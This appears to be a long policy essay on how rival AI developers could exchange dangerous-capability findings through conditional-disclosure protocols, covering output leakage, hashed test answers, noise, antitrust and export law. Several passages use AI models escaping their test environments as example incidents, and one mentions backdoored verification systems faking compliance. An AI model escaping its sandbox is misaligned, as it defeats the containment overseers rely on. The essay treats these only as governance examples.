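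In the same way, if A scored 72 and B scored 41, A learns from the refusal that B is below 60, while B learns nothing. Only the developer with the more dangerous model learns that it is ahead. This is mildly reassuring, since the danger in Ding's model comes from a rival that thinks it is behind. It is less reassuring between states, because a government that knows it is ahead may act more boldly.

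*Optimal Accuracy-Privacy Trade-Off for Secure Multi-Party Computations* (2018) measures such leaks in bits and takes into account what the attacker enters. If A thinks all 101 scores are equally likely, its uncertainty about B's score is 6.66 bits. If A enters a high score, true or false, it learns 0.97 bits on average. Even a leak this small can matter, because whether B has crossed the danger threshold may be the main thing A wants to know.

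### Seven answers are enough

The leak grows quickly if the threshold can change. This could happen if A and B check the condition before they swap reports, and A keeps suggesting new thresholds to find one that both can meet.

| Threshold | Did both reach it? | Scores B could still have |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | No | 0–49 |
| 25 | Yes | 25–49 |
| 37 | Yes | 37–49 |
| 43 | No | 37–42 |
| 40 | Yes | 40–42 |
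| 41 | Yes | 41–42 |
| 42 | No | 41 |

Each answer roughly halves the range, and seven are always enough because 2⁷ = 128 is more than 101. A never had to lie, since its score of 72 is above every threshold it suggested. B has learned only that A scored at least 41.

A fixed threshold also leaks information if the developers keep using it. If A's score is already above the threshold and the answer changes from "no" in March to "yes" in June, A knows roughly when B's models became dangerous. After a few years of this on several tests, A would have a fairly good record of how fast B was progressing.

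Totals across a group are safer, but only if the group is large. *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (Baccarini, Blanton and Zou, 2022) examines the average salaries that Boston employers computed to look for pay gaps between men and women. The designers of the Boston study had recommended at least five contributors. Baccarini and colleagues calculate that the target of an attack loses less than 5% of the uncertainty protecting its salary if there are at least five contributors besides the attacker and the target. Reducing the loss to 1% takes 24 other contributors. Six companies piloted the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, so if one tried to learn another's data, there would be only four other contributors.

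Repeating the calculation with a different group leaks more. If six developers report a total of 14 escapes from test environments, and the total without developer B is 11, then B had three. Baccarini and colleagues find that it is safest to replace half the participants between runs. The second run then reveals about 30% as much about a targeted participant as the first did. But there are too few leading AI developers to replace half the group.

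### Fishing for hazards

When developers A and B compare lists of hazard codes, B can test whether A has found a hazard that B only suspects, even if the comparison reveals only the number of matches. Suppose B enters five codes, including number 37, and gets three matches. It then drops 37 and runs the comparison again. If the count falls to two, A has found hazard 37. *AnonPSI* (2023) calls this a membership inference attack and describes exact and statistical versions. It warns that the count is most revealing when there are few matches, which developers with short lists should expect.

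The best remedy is to accept only codes that an evaluator has signed. Otherwise the developers have to limit the number of comparisons as well as the length of the lists.

The catalogue of codes may also leak information. Before A and B can compare findings, they have to agree on which hazards to list, and if A insists on adding an obscure one, B may suspect that A has found it.

### Hashmarks and the exam nobody should read

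*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to publish a test of dangerous knowledge without publishing the answers. Experts write questions and hash the correct answers. Each expert then answers the others' questions and hashes those answers too. An auditor, who sees only the hashed answers, keeps the questions for which enough hashes match and publishes them with the hashes. A developer can put the questions to its own model, hash the replies and count the matches.

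The answers have to be exact, or the hashes won't match. They also have to be hard to guess, which rules out yes-or-no questions, since anyone could hash both words. Bricman therefore suggests asking about things like the standard name of an obscure chemical, and using a deliberately slow hash function that takes a processor core about a minute per guess. Each question is hashed together with its answer, so an attacker has to start again for every question.

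That would stop a hobbyist but probably not an AI developer. Trying a million chemical names would take 1,000 cores about 17 hours, which costs roughly $800 per question at 5 cents per core-hour. A good model could also rank the names by likelihood. If the right one is among its first 100 guesses, a single core finds it in less than two hours. Bricman replies that a model which can narrow the list that far already has some of the knowledge. That is fair, but the attacker still gains confirmation of the answer.

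Bricman points out that even if a developer reveals only how many answers were right, an attacker could change one answer and see whether the total falls. The same trick exposes hazard 37. Ordinary private tests have a similar weakness. *CapBencher*, which proposes another way to publish tests without fully disclosing the answers, notes that developers can tune a model to a hidden test by repeatedly submitting the model and seeing its score.

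The questions may be more dangerous than the answers, because anyone can read them and a list of what experts worry about shows what is worth trying. Bricman recalls that al-Qaeda took up biological weapons only after its enemies had repeatedly said how simple they were to make. One defence is to hide the serious questions among harmless ones, but this makes the score harder to interpret. If only 10% of the questions matter, a model could score 90% and miss all of the ones that matter, or score 10% and get every one of them right. Both cases are very unlikely, as Bricman says, but smaller distortions of the same kind are plausible.

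Nobody can hash the questions, because the model has to read them. Evaluators usually send them to a service that the developer runs. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that evaluators have to trust the developer not to record the questions. The enclave trial that Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August was meant to solve this problem. The problem is more serious between rivals, because A's questions would show B which dangers A knows how to look for.

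### Asking is already a signal

Developers can reveal a lot before the protocol starts. If developer A proposes a threshold of 60 on a bioweapons test, developer B will suspect that A's model scored at least 60, because A would gain little from a condition it couldn't meet. Agreeing to take part suggests a developer has something to exchange. Refusing to repeat a check after releasing a new model suggests the result has changed.

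Timing can be just as revealing. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A has made a serious finding this month. B also thinks A would ask for an exchange 80% of the time if it had, and 5% of the time if it hadn't. When the request arrives, the chance that A has a finding rises to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%.

No improvement to the cryptography inside the protocol would change this number.

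Von Ahn, Hopper and Langford, in *Covert Two-Party Computation*, designed a protocol that hides the request as well. In one of their examples, the same hacker has attacked two competing online retailers. They could find the hacker by combining their logs, but a retailer that admitted being attacked would lose customers to the other if the other had not been attacked.

In their method, a public rule sets the starting point in advance, for example the first message after 5 p.m. A retailer that wants to compare logs hides the protocol's messages inside its normal communications. If both retailers do so and the result is favourable, both learn the result. Otherwise, neither can tell whether the other was taking part or just sending ordinary messages. Couteau (2016) describes the same guarantee for larger groups, where nobody learns who else took part if anyone is missing.

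This is difficult to achieve. A zero-knowledge proof that a party is following the protocol would reveal that a protocol is running, so von Ahn and colleagues had to protect against cheating in another way. *Efficient Covert Two-Party Computation* (Jarecki, 2016) described earlier general-purpose covert protocols as orders of magnitude less efficient than ordinary secure computation. Speed would hardly matter for comparing two scores, but two companies that had already negotiated a contract and installed the software would have little left to hide about their participation.

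A fixed schedule is much simpler. A and B could run the protocol on the first Monday of every quarter, whether or not they had anything to report. A developer with no finding would enter a low score and send a meaningless encrypted file of the standard length. The timing would then reveal nothing, as long as neither side ever skipped a date. But a finding made the day after a run would have to wait almost three months, and every run would produce another answer for the other side to analyse.

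### Limiting the answers

A yes-or-no output can reveal at most one bit per run, so three answers can't reliably narrow 101 possible scores to fewer than 13. The simplest protection is therefore to allow one run for each new model, at a threshold that never changes. But a developer that gets a "no" then can't find out whether it was a near miss, and a typing error can waste the model's only run.

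Someone also has to count the runs. With secure multiparty computation, each developer can keep its own count and refuse to exceed the limit. If both agreed on the limit beforehand, refusing reveals nothing. An enclave that erases its memory after every run can't keep a count, so the program should start only with a new, numbered permission from both developers.

### Adding noise

Evans and colleagues identify differential privacy as the main way to control leakage through outputs. The idea is to add enough randomness that nobody can be sure what any one participant entered. In the definition that Beimel and colleagues use, changing one participant's input can change the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of e^ε:

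Pr[output | original inputs] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output | one input changed].

A smaller ε gives more privacy. For a count, the standard method is to add a random number from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with a scale of 1/ε in this case.

Suppose six developers want to know how many of them have seen a model escape its test environment, and they choose ε = 0.5. If developer A thinks there is a 50% chance that developer B has had an escape, the answer can raise that estimate to at most e^0.5 / (1 + e^0.5), or 62%, even if the other four developers tell A what they entered. But the noise has a scale of 2, so the answer will be wrong by more than 2 about 37% of the time. If three developers had seen an escape, the count could easily come out as one or five, which would make it nearly useless. The same noise would hardly affect a count of 1,000 incidents if each incident were a separate input,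 but it would then protect only single incidents, not a developer's whole record.

The developers should generate the noise jointly inside the secure computation. Otherwise, each would have to randomise its own answer before publishing it. *Differentially Private Multi-party Computation* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2014) proves that this method is the best possible when each party holds one bit and everyone sees every message. At ε = 0.5, each developer would publish its true answer 62% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The typical error in the total would be about 4.8, compared with 2.8 for the joint method.

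Even with noise, the developers must limit the number of runs, because the values of ε add up. After seven counts with fresh noise, the total is 3.5, and A's suspicion could rise from 50% to as high as 97%. The guarantee also assumes that the developers' results are independent, as Kairouz and colleagues emphasise. If A and B train similar models, an escape by A's model is evidence about B's before they compute anything.

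Noise is dangerous when the answer determines whether a report is released. If the program flipped its decision 25% of the time, a quarter of the exchanges it should refuse would go ahead. The developers could instead allow errors in one direction only, so that the program refuses every exchange that doesn't meet the condition and a quarter of those that do. If A scored 72 and thought there was a 50% chance that B qualified, a refusal would lower that estimate to 20% instead of zero.

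This protects B reasonably well but prevents a quarter of the useful exchanges. The program must use the same random choice whenever the developers enter the same two sealed scores. If it made a new choice each time, three refusals in a row would lower A's estimate to 1.5%.

### Dummy entries

Developers can hide the length of their hazard lists by padding them to a fixed length with dummy codes that match nothing. To hide the number of matches, they need dummy codes that sometimes match. *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem* (2021) describes how to add these so that the total number of matches is differentially private and neither side can tell which matches are false. If the two lists share two real hazards and 11 dummy codes happen to match, each developer sees 13 matches and can't simply subtract the false ones.

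Adding dummies to hide the number of matches suits advertisers with millions of customers better than developers with a handful of findings, because the dummies would far outnumber the developers' real matches. The method also relies on both sides adding dummies honestly. *PrivacyGo* (2025), which uses dummies to protect advertising data, acknowledges that a party can learn the exact number of matches by skipping the step that generates its dummies. Rivals would need a protocol that made each side prove it had added its dummies.

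### No way to take a report back

If B finds a marking error after an exchange and lowers its score from 61 to 55, B still knows A's elicitation methods, so the rule should favour refusing an exchange.

If A considers a wrongful release nine times as bad as a missed exchange, it should release its report only when it is at least 90% sure that B's model meets the threshold. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3, a single score of 60 leaves about a 50% chance that the model's true average is lower. With no other evidence about the model, B would need to score about 64 for A to be 90% sure.

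A waiting period would give both sides time to find mistakes, but B mustn't be able to learn that the answer is "yes" and then withdraw. With secure multiparty computation, the developers can finish the calculation and wait a week before exchanging their final shares. Until then, neither knows the answer. They can also split each report into parts with separate conditions, setting a low threshold for sharing a warning about the danger and a much higher one for sharing the elicitation methods. However, each extra condition produces another answer, which can itself reveal information.

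A refusal may not keep a report secret permanently. In the key-swapping protocol, A and B start by sending each other their encrypted reports, so B still has A's file after a refusal. If A's key later leaks, B can read the report without meeting the agreed conditions. A could instead send B only a hash of the encrypted file and leave the file with a storage company, with instructions to delete it if the answer is no.

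## Agreeing on conditions, the law, and trusted intermediaries

Before developers A and B run any of these protocols, they have to agree on what a score of 60 means. Real developers mostly write their own tests and use their own methods of drawing out a model's abilities, so one company's 60 could be another's 40 or 80. The developers also need somebody to settle disputes and a lawyer's opinion on whether they may exchange the reports.

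### Writing a condition that a computer can check

The number of attempts alone can change a score greatly. If a model solves a typical task 20% of the time, it will solve it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. Two developers with identical models could therefore report scores of 20% and 89% if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten.

A usable condition has to settle such details in advance. "Both models are dangerous" might become:

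- An evaluator draws 200 questions after both developers have committed to their models.
- Each model runs with its safeguards switched off and gets five attempts at each question. Its most frequent answer counts.
- Each developer may spend up to $50,000 of computing on prompts and extra training beforehand.
- The developers exchange reports if both models answer at least 120 questions correctly.

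The third line sets a budget but doesn't specify the methods, because A's elicitation methods are among the things A wants to protect. The score therefore measures A's model and A's skill together. That seems reasonable for judging danger, but a developer with weak methods may never receive the report that would have revealed the danger in its own model. An evaluator could apply one standard set of methods to both models, but those methods would need to be nearly as good as A's.

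If the developers won't use a common test, each can run its own test on the same publicly downloadable models, and they can compare the scores. Suppose one model scores 40 on A's test and 30 on B's, and another scores 80 and 60. Drawing a straight line between these results, a 60 on A's test corresponds to a 45 on B's. This works only if the tests measure roughly the same ability, and it is least reliable for models stronger than any public one, which the developers care about most.

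Incidents are harder to define than scores. The Frontier Model Forum warns that vague definitions let each company interpret the criteria differently, which makes reports hard to compare. A condition such as "both of us have had an escape" would have to become a list of factual questions, such as whether the model reached a machine outside the test environment, whether anyone had authorised it to, and whether a failed attempt counts. The Forum thinks companies should share near misses voluntarily rather than be required to report them.

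Governments could work on such definitions without revealing much sensitive information. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts what the British and American AI institutes might tell their counterparts in other countries. Evaluation standards and definitions of incidents are safe to share by default. Sharing detailed evaluation methods should be decided case by case, because leaked elicitation methods could help someone misuse a model. Test results for unreleased models should not be shared across the network of institutes, though an institute might still give them to a close ally. By this sorting, rivals can fairly safely discuss most of what goes into a release condition, but not the reports that the condition protects.

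### Disputes, appeals and duties after release

If A thinks a refusal is wrong, it could appeal to an evaluator, who could open the sealed logs, repeat part of the test and order a second run if they find a mistake. But if the evaluator rejects the appeal, A becomes more certain that B's model is below the threshold. To limit what A learns this way, the agreement should allow only one appeal per model, and the evaluator should give no reasons for the decision.

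If B has received a report it should never have had, an arbitrator can only decide what B owes, which might be a fixed sum or a comparable report of its own. Companies can use private arbitration to keep the reports out of public court files. States could refer the dispute to a joint commission, like the one in Perry and Zhukov's warhead scheme, but a commission with equal numbers from each side can easily deadlock.

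After a proper exchange, B has to keep A's methods away from its product teams. The Forum's members may use what they receive only for listed safety purposes, but the same engineer might both repair safeguards and train the next model. Companies planning a merger have a similar problem, and they often set up "clean teams", small groups that may read the other company's secrets but may not work on competing products for a while. A few safety researchers might accept that restriction for one report, but they would be less willing if reports arrived every quarter.

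A may also want B to act on the report, for example by fixing a shared flaw within 30 days. The agreement should specify when outside defenders will learn of the flaw. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to model AI that helps both attackers and defenders, and finds that giving defenders access first creates a protective gap. That is an argument for telling defenders before telling more AI companies.

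Reading a report can create legal duties too. Suppose B searches its own records after reading A's report and discovers that its model caused a serious incident last month. B may have to tell a regulator. The Forum warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to such obligations. The warning is probably right, but exempting B from reporting would let it keep quiet about the incident. Regulators could instead promise not to penalise B for finding the incident late.

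The online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the Forum's full agreement isn't public, so outsiders don't know how the Forum would enforce it after a breach, or whether it would.

### The channels that exist in late 2026

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement comes closest to an exchange between rivals. Sharing is voluntary and restricted to members, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers next.

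Nothing in these public descriptions indicates that one member's disclosure depends on another's. Membership is itself a crude condition for access, but a member could in principle receive a lot of information while sharing very little.

Government institutes receive findings from developers and produce their own. In March 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a research agreement with OpenMined, whose software ran the enclave trials. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the agreement's purpose as testing AI systems while keeping the data, models or benchmarks confidential. The announcement covers research that will inform voluntary standards but does not mention passing findings between companies. The agreement would still give a government body experience with the tools that a release condition needs.

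State laws require developers to report safety incidents to the government, but little of that information reaches their rivals. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and rivals will see only anonymous totals in an annual summary. A high score on a bioweapons test is not an incident under this law, so developer A would not have to report its score of 72. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident.

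The Paris Call, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, covers alerts between companies as well as alerts to governments. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories commit to early warning only in general terms. They merely "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They also agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, which would make release conditions easier to write.

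The Dutch government's page lists nine states and nine companies as signatories to the declaration, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives a count of six states and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Three of the Forum's six members (Amazon, Google and Meta) are missing from the Dutch list, so an alert system built on the declaration would start with large gaps.

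An older proposal would give the government a more active role. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), O'Brien and colleagues suggest a clearing house called the coordinator. Developers and evaluators would send it evidence of dangerous capabilities, and it would pass the important reports to defenders, such as government agencies, who could analyse the threat and respond. This resembles the confidential channel in Ding's model. A rival would learn of a finding only if the coordinator decided that the rival needed to know.

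| Channel | Who sees the finding | Does release depend on reciprocity? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | No published rule requires it |
| CAISI and OpenMined | Nobody yet, since this is research | Not part of the announced research |
| SB 53 | California's emergency office, with totals for the public | No |
| RAISE Act | New York State, from 2027 | No |
| Paris Call | Not yet decided | No |
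| O'Brien and colleagues' proposal | A coordinator, then selected defenders | No |

This makes sense for the compulsory channels, because a regulator that has to learn about an accident can't wait until a second company has had one too.

### When rivals may talk to each other

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by their overall effect on competition, an approach called the rule of reason. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to an exchange of safety findings, unless the reports also revealed things like prices or launch dates.

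Making restraint conditional on what other developers do is much riskier for rivals. Lawfare reports that Anthropic has written that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A competition lawyer may read this as an offer to restrict output, even if a safety researcher sees it as a sensible answer to a race.

On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. They claim this could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on public statements rather than leaked documents and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Anthropic's chief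 executive, Dario Amodei, had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that his company would not wait for one. The plaintiffs present Amodei's statement as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's as evidence of intent.

Good motives may not be much of a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous engineering, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the problem. A specialist quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case to argue that agencies may not be allowed to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition.

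A release condition under which two developers exchange reports if both models score at least 60 is an agreement about information, while one under which they both delay their launches is an agreement about output. But in DiGiovanni and Clifton's war example, a promise about later conduct makes disclosure safe, so the most useful promises may also carry the most legal risk. A narrower promise, not to use A's elicitation methods in B's products, looks more like an ordinary confidentiality clause and is probably easier to defend.

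Cryptography helps by keeping launch dates and research plans out of the exchange. But an encrypted channel could look suspicious to a regulator that can't read it, so the developers should keep sealed records of each exchange that they can open for an investigator. Using a covert protocol to hide the exchange would be a serious mistake.

The number of participants also matters. Until 2023, American agencies had a rule of thumb that they would not normally challenge a survey of health care prices or wages if a third party ran it, the data was more than three months old, and at least five providers contributed to each figure, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. Six AI developers pooling old incident counts would have met similar conditions fairly well, but two rivals swapping their latest reports would not have.

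A strict reciprocity rule can also shut out small companies that have no comparable finding to offer. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, called the large companies' plans for joint safety rules "a cartel by another name" (quoted in Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*).

### An exemption or a letter

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of competition law may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite caution from their companies' lawyers as a central reason they don't collaborate more. The US antitrust agencies made matters worse in late 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. They have since opened a joint inquiry into new guidance,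 which the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has urged them to extend to AI safety.

Some members of Congress want to go further. The U.S. Senate bill *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) addresses how competition law applies to companies that share information about the risks of advanced models. The bill would set strict limits, according to a summary from the office of Senator Adam Schiff, one of its sponsors. Companies would carry the burden of proof and have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action. Related wording in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would protect good-faith exchanges of information and some coordination of delays.

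An exemption would be politically difficult. Yildirim reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* shows that the wider administration shares his suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose rules for structuring safety talks instead. Most of the specialists the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance.

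Developers may not need an antitrust exemption to exchange findings. The Forum's members have shared jailbreaks for more than a year without one. OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, pointed out that airlines are already allowed to share sensitive information for safety. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share information about cyber threats without liability under competition law, according to ArcaMax, although its long-term renewal has stalled. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

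The best route for A and B is probably a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a plan. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, similarly argues that policymakers already have the tools they need. A computable release condition helps here because the developers can give officials the exact rule and source code. But these letters can be slow, and one of the Chamber's specialists asked for "prompt (!)" replies. A letter also wouldn't stop consumers from suing.

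### Export controls and state secrets

An exchange between developers in hostile countries must also comply with export controls. Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers may have to check their work against the US Commerce Control List, which includes some encryption software. A and B might therefore need advice about the protocol's code as well as the reports, although most published code is exempt.

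Encrypting a report doesn't get round these controls. Under American rules, sending unclassified data with strong end-to-end encryption usually doesn't count as an export, but this exception doesn't cover files deliberately stored in China or Russia. The rules also treat knowingly handing over the key the same as handing over the data. In the key-swapping protocol, the encrypted file crosses the border before anyone knows whether the scores qualify. If A's report contained controlled technology, A would need a licence before the protocol began, even though the report might never be released.

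Classified findings raise a similar problem. An official normally decides whether a foreign government may see a particular secret, but under conditional disclosure a program makes the final decision. The official would have to approve in advance everything the program could release, without knowing what their own government would receive in return. Some governments might accept this for a short warning, but it is hard to imagine any accepting it for a full report on biological weapons.

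### What rival states could work on together

Bucknall and colleagues judge areas of AI safety research by four risks. Cooperation might advance dangerous AI everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to cause harm. They conclude that the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals are methods of verifying claims about AI systems and shared protocols, such as safety frameworks and standards for reporting incidents.

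Verification scores well because it mostly confirms existing claims and does little to improve a model. The parties can also limit what they check, as countries did under the Open Skies Treaty when they flew over one another's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. The main danger is that one side will hide a backdoor in the verification system and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such systems in the open and paying people who find flaws. Joint development should also make both sides more willing to trust the result.

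Shared protocols are low-risk because they usually contain what everyone already knows, and nobody needs access to a rival's systems. Their drawback is that governments often try to steer international standards towards their own companies' products.

Bucknall and colleagues find shared infrastructure and joint evaluations harder to cooperate on. Computers that run safety research can also train dangerous models, and joint tests may expose elicitation methods or require access to the other side's systems. They don't rule out either area. For example, testing whether models produce false or biased content carries less risk than testing their skill at cyberattacks.

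These are expert judgements rather than trial results, but they suggest a sensible order of work. The tools for conditional disclosure fall mostly under verification, and the reports they would release fall mostly under evaluation. Two states could therefore build a protocol together and try to break it, using invented reports, long before they trusted it with real ones. Academics could start, because researchers in the United States and China already collaborate more than those in any other two countries. Their governments have done far less together on AI, though in November 2024 they agreed to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons under human control.

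### Would a trusted person do?

A trusted intermediary could do much of this work without cryptography, using two laptops in a locked room. An expert can recognize when two differently worded reports describe the same danger, and can ask questions when something looks odd. Whatever protocol the developers use, they also need an evaluator to run the tests and sign the scores. If they already trust that evaluator with their models, they may have little reason to use cryptography to hide a report from it.

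Aviation offers an encouraging precedent for sharing safety information through a trusted intermediary. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and mistakes from pilots, air-traffic controllers and others. It removes the names before publishing the lessons, and the regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. The system didn't need advanced cryptography because people trusted NASA to keep their names from the regulator. But it is only evidence that people will report mistakes to an intermediary. It doesn't show that they would share valuable secrets, since a pilot's report of a bad landing doesn't help a rival compete.

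Whether a protocol is worth the extra expense depends on how often the developers use it. Suppose A's report is worth $30 million to a rival, and an intermediary such as a law firm has a 1% chance of leaking it. The expected loss is $300,000 per exchange. If a protocol costs $2 million more than the intermediary and removes this risk entirely, it pays for itself after seven exchanges. If the chance of a leak is 0.1%, it takes 67 exchanges. These numbers are invented, but a handful of developers with one or two serious findings a year could easily decide that a law firm was good enough.

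The best argument against the intermediary is that a person who has read the reports can later change jobs, and a court or parliament can demand their notes. The Commons committee's request for METR's unredacted report shows how quickly such material attracts attention. If an enclave has erased its memory, there is nothing to hand over. But companies that expect a lawsuit generally have a duty to preserve relevant evidence, so developers facing a case like the September one might not be free to erase everything.

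Intermediaries can also depend on the companies they are supposed to check. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission to see its next model has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer. Companies can't put this kind of pressure on a protocol, but they can still flatter or threaten the people who write and maintain it.

Two companies in the same country can divide the work between an evaluator and the protocol. The evaluator runs the tests and signs the scores. The protocol checks the signatures and exchanges the reports, so the evaluator never reads the reports. The evaluator still sees the models' answers, but it doesn't learn A's best elicitation methods unless A has to use them in front of it. Two hostile states could form a joint team of evaluators, but each side would have to assume that the other's members would tell their own government everything they saw.
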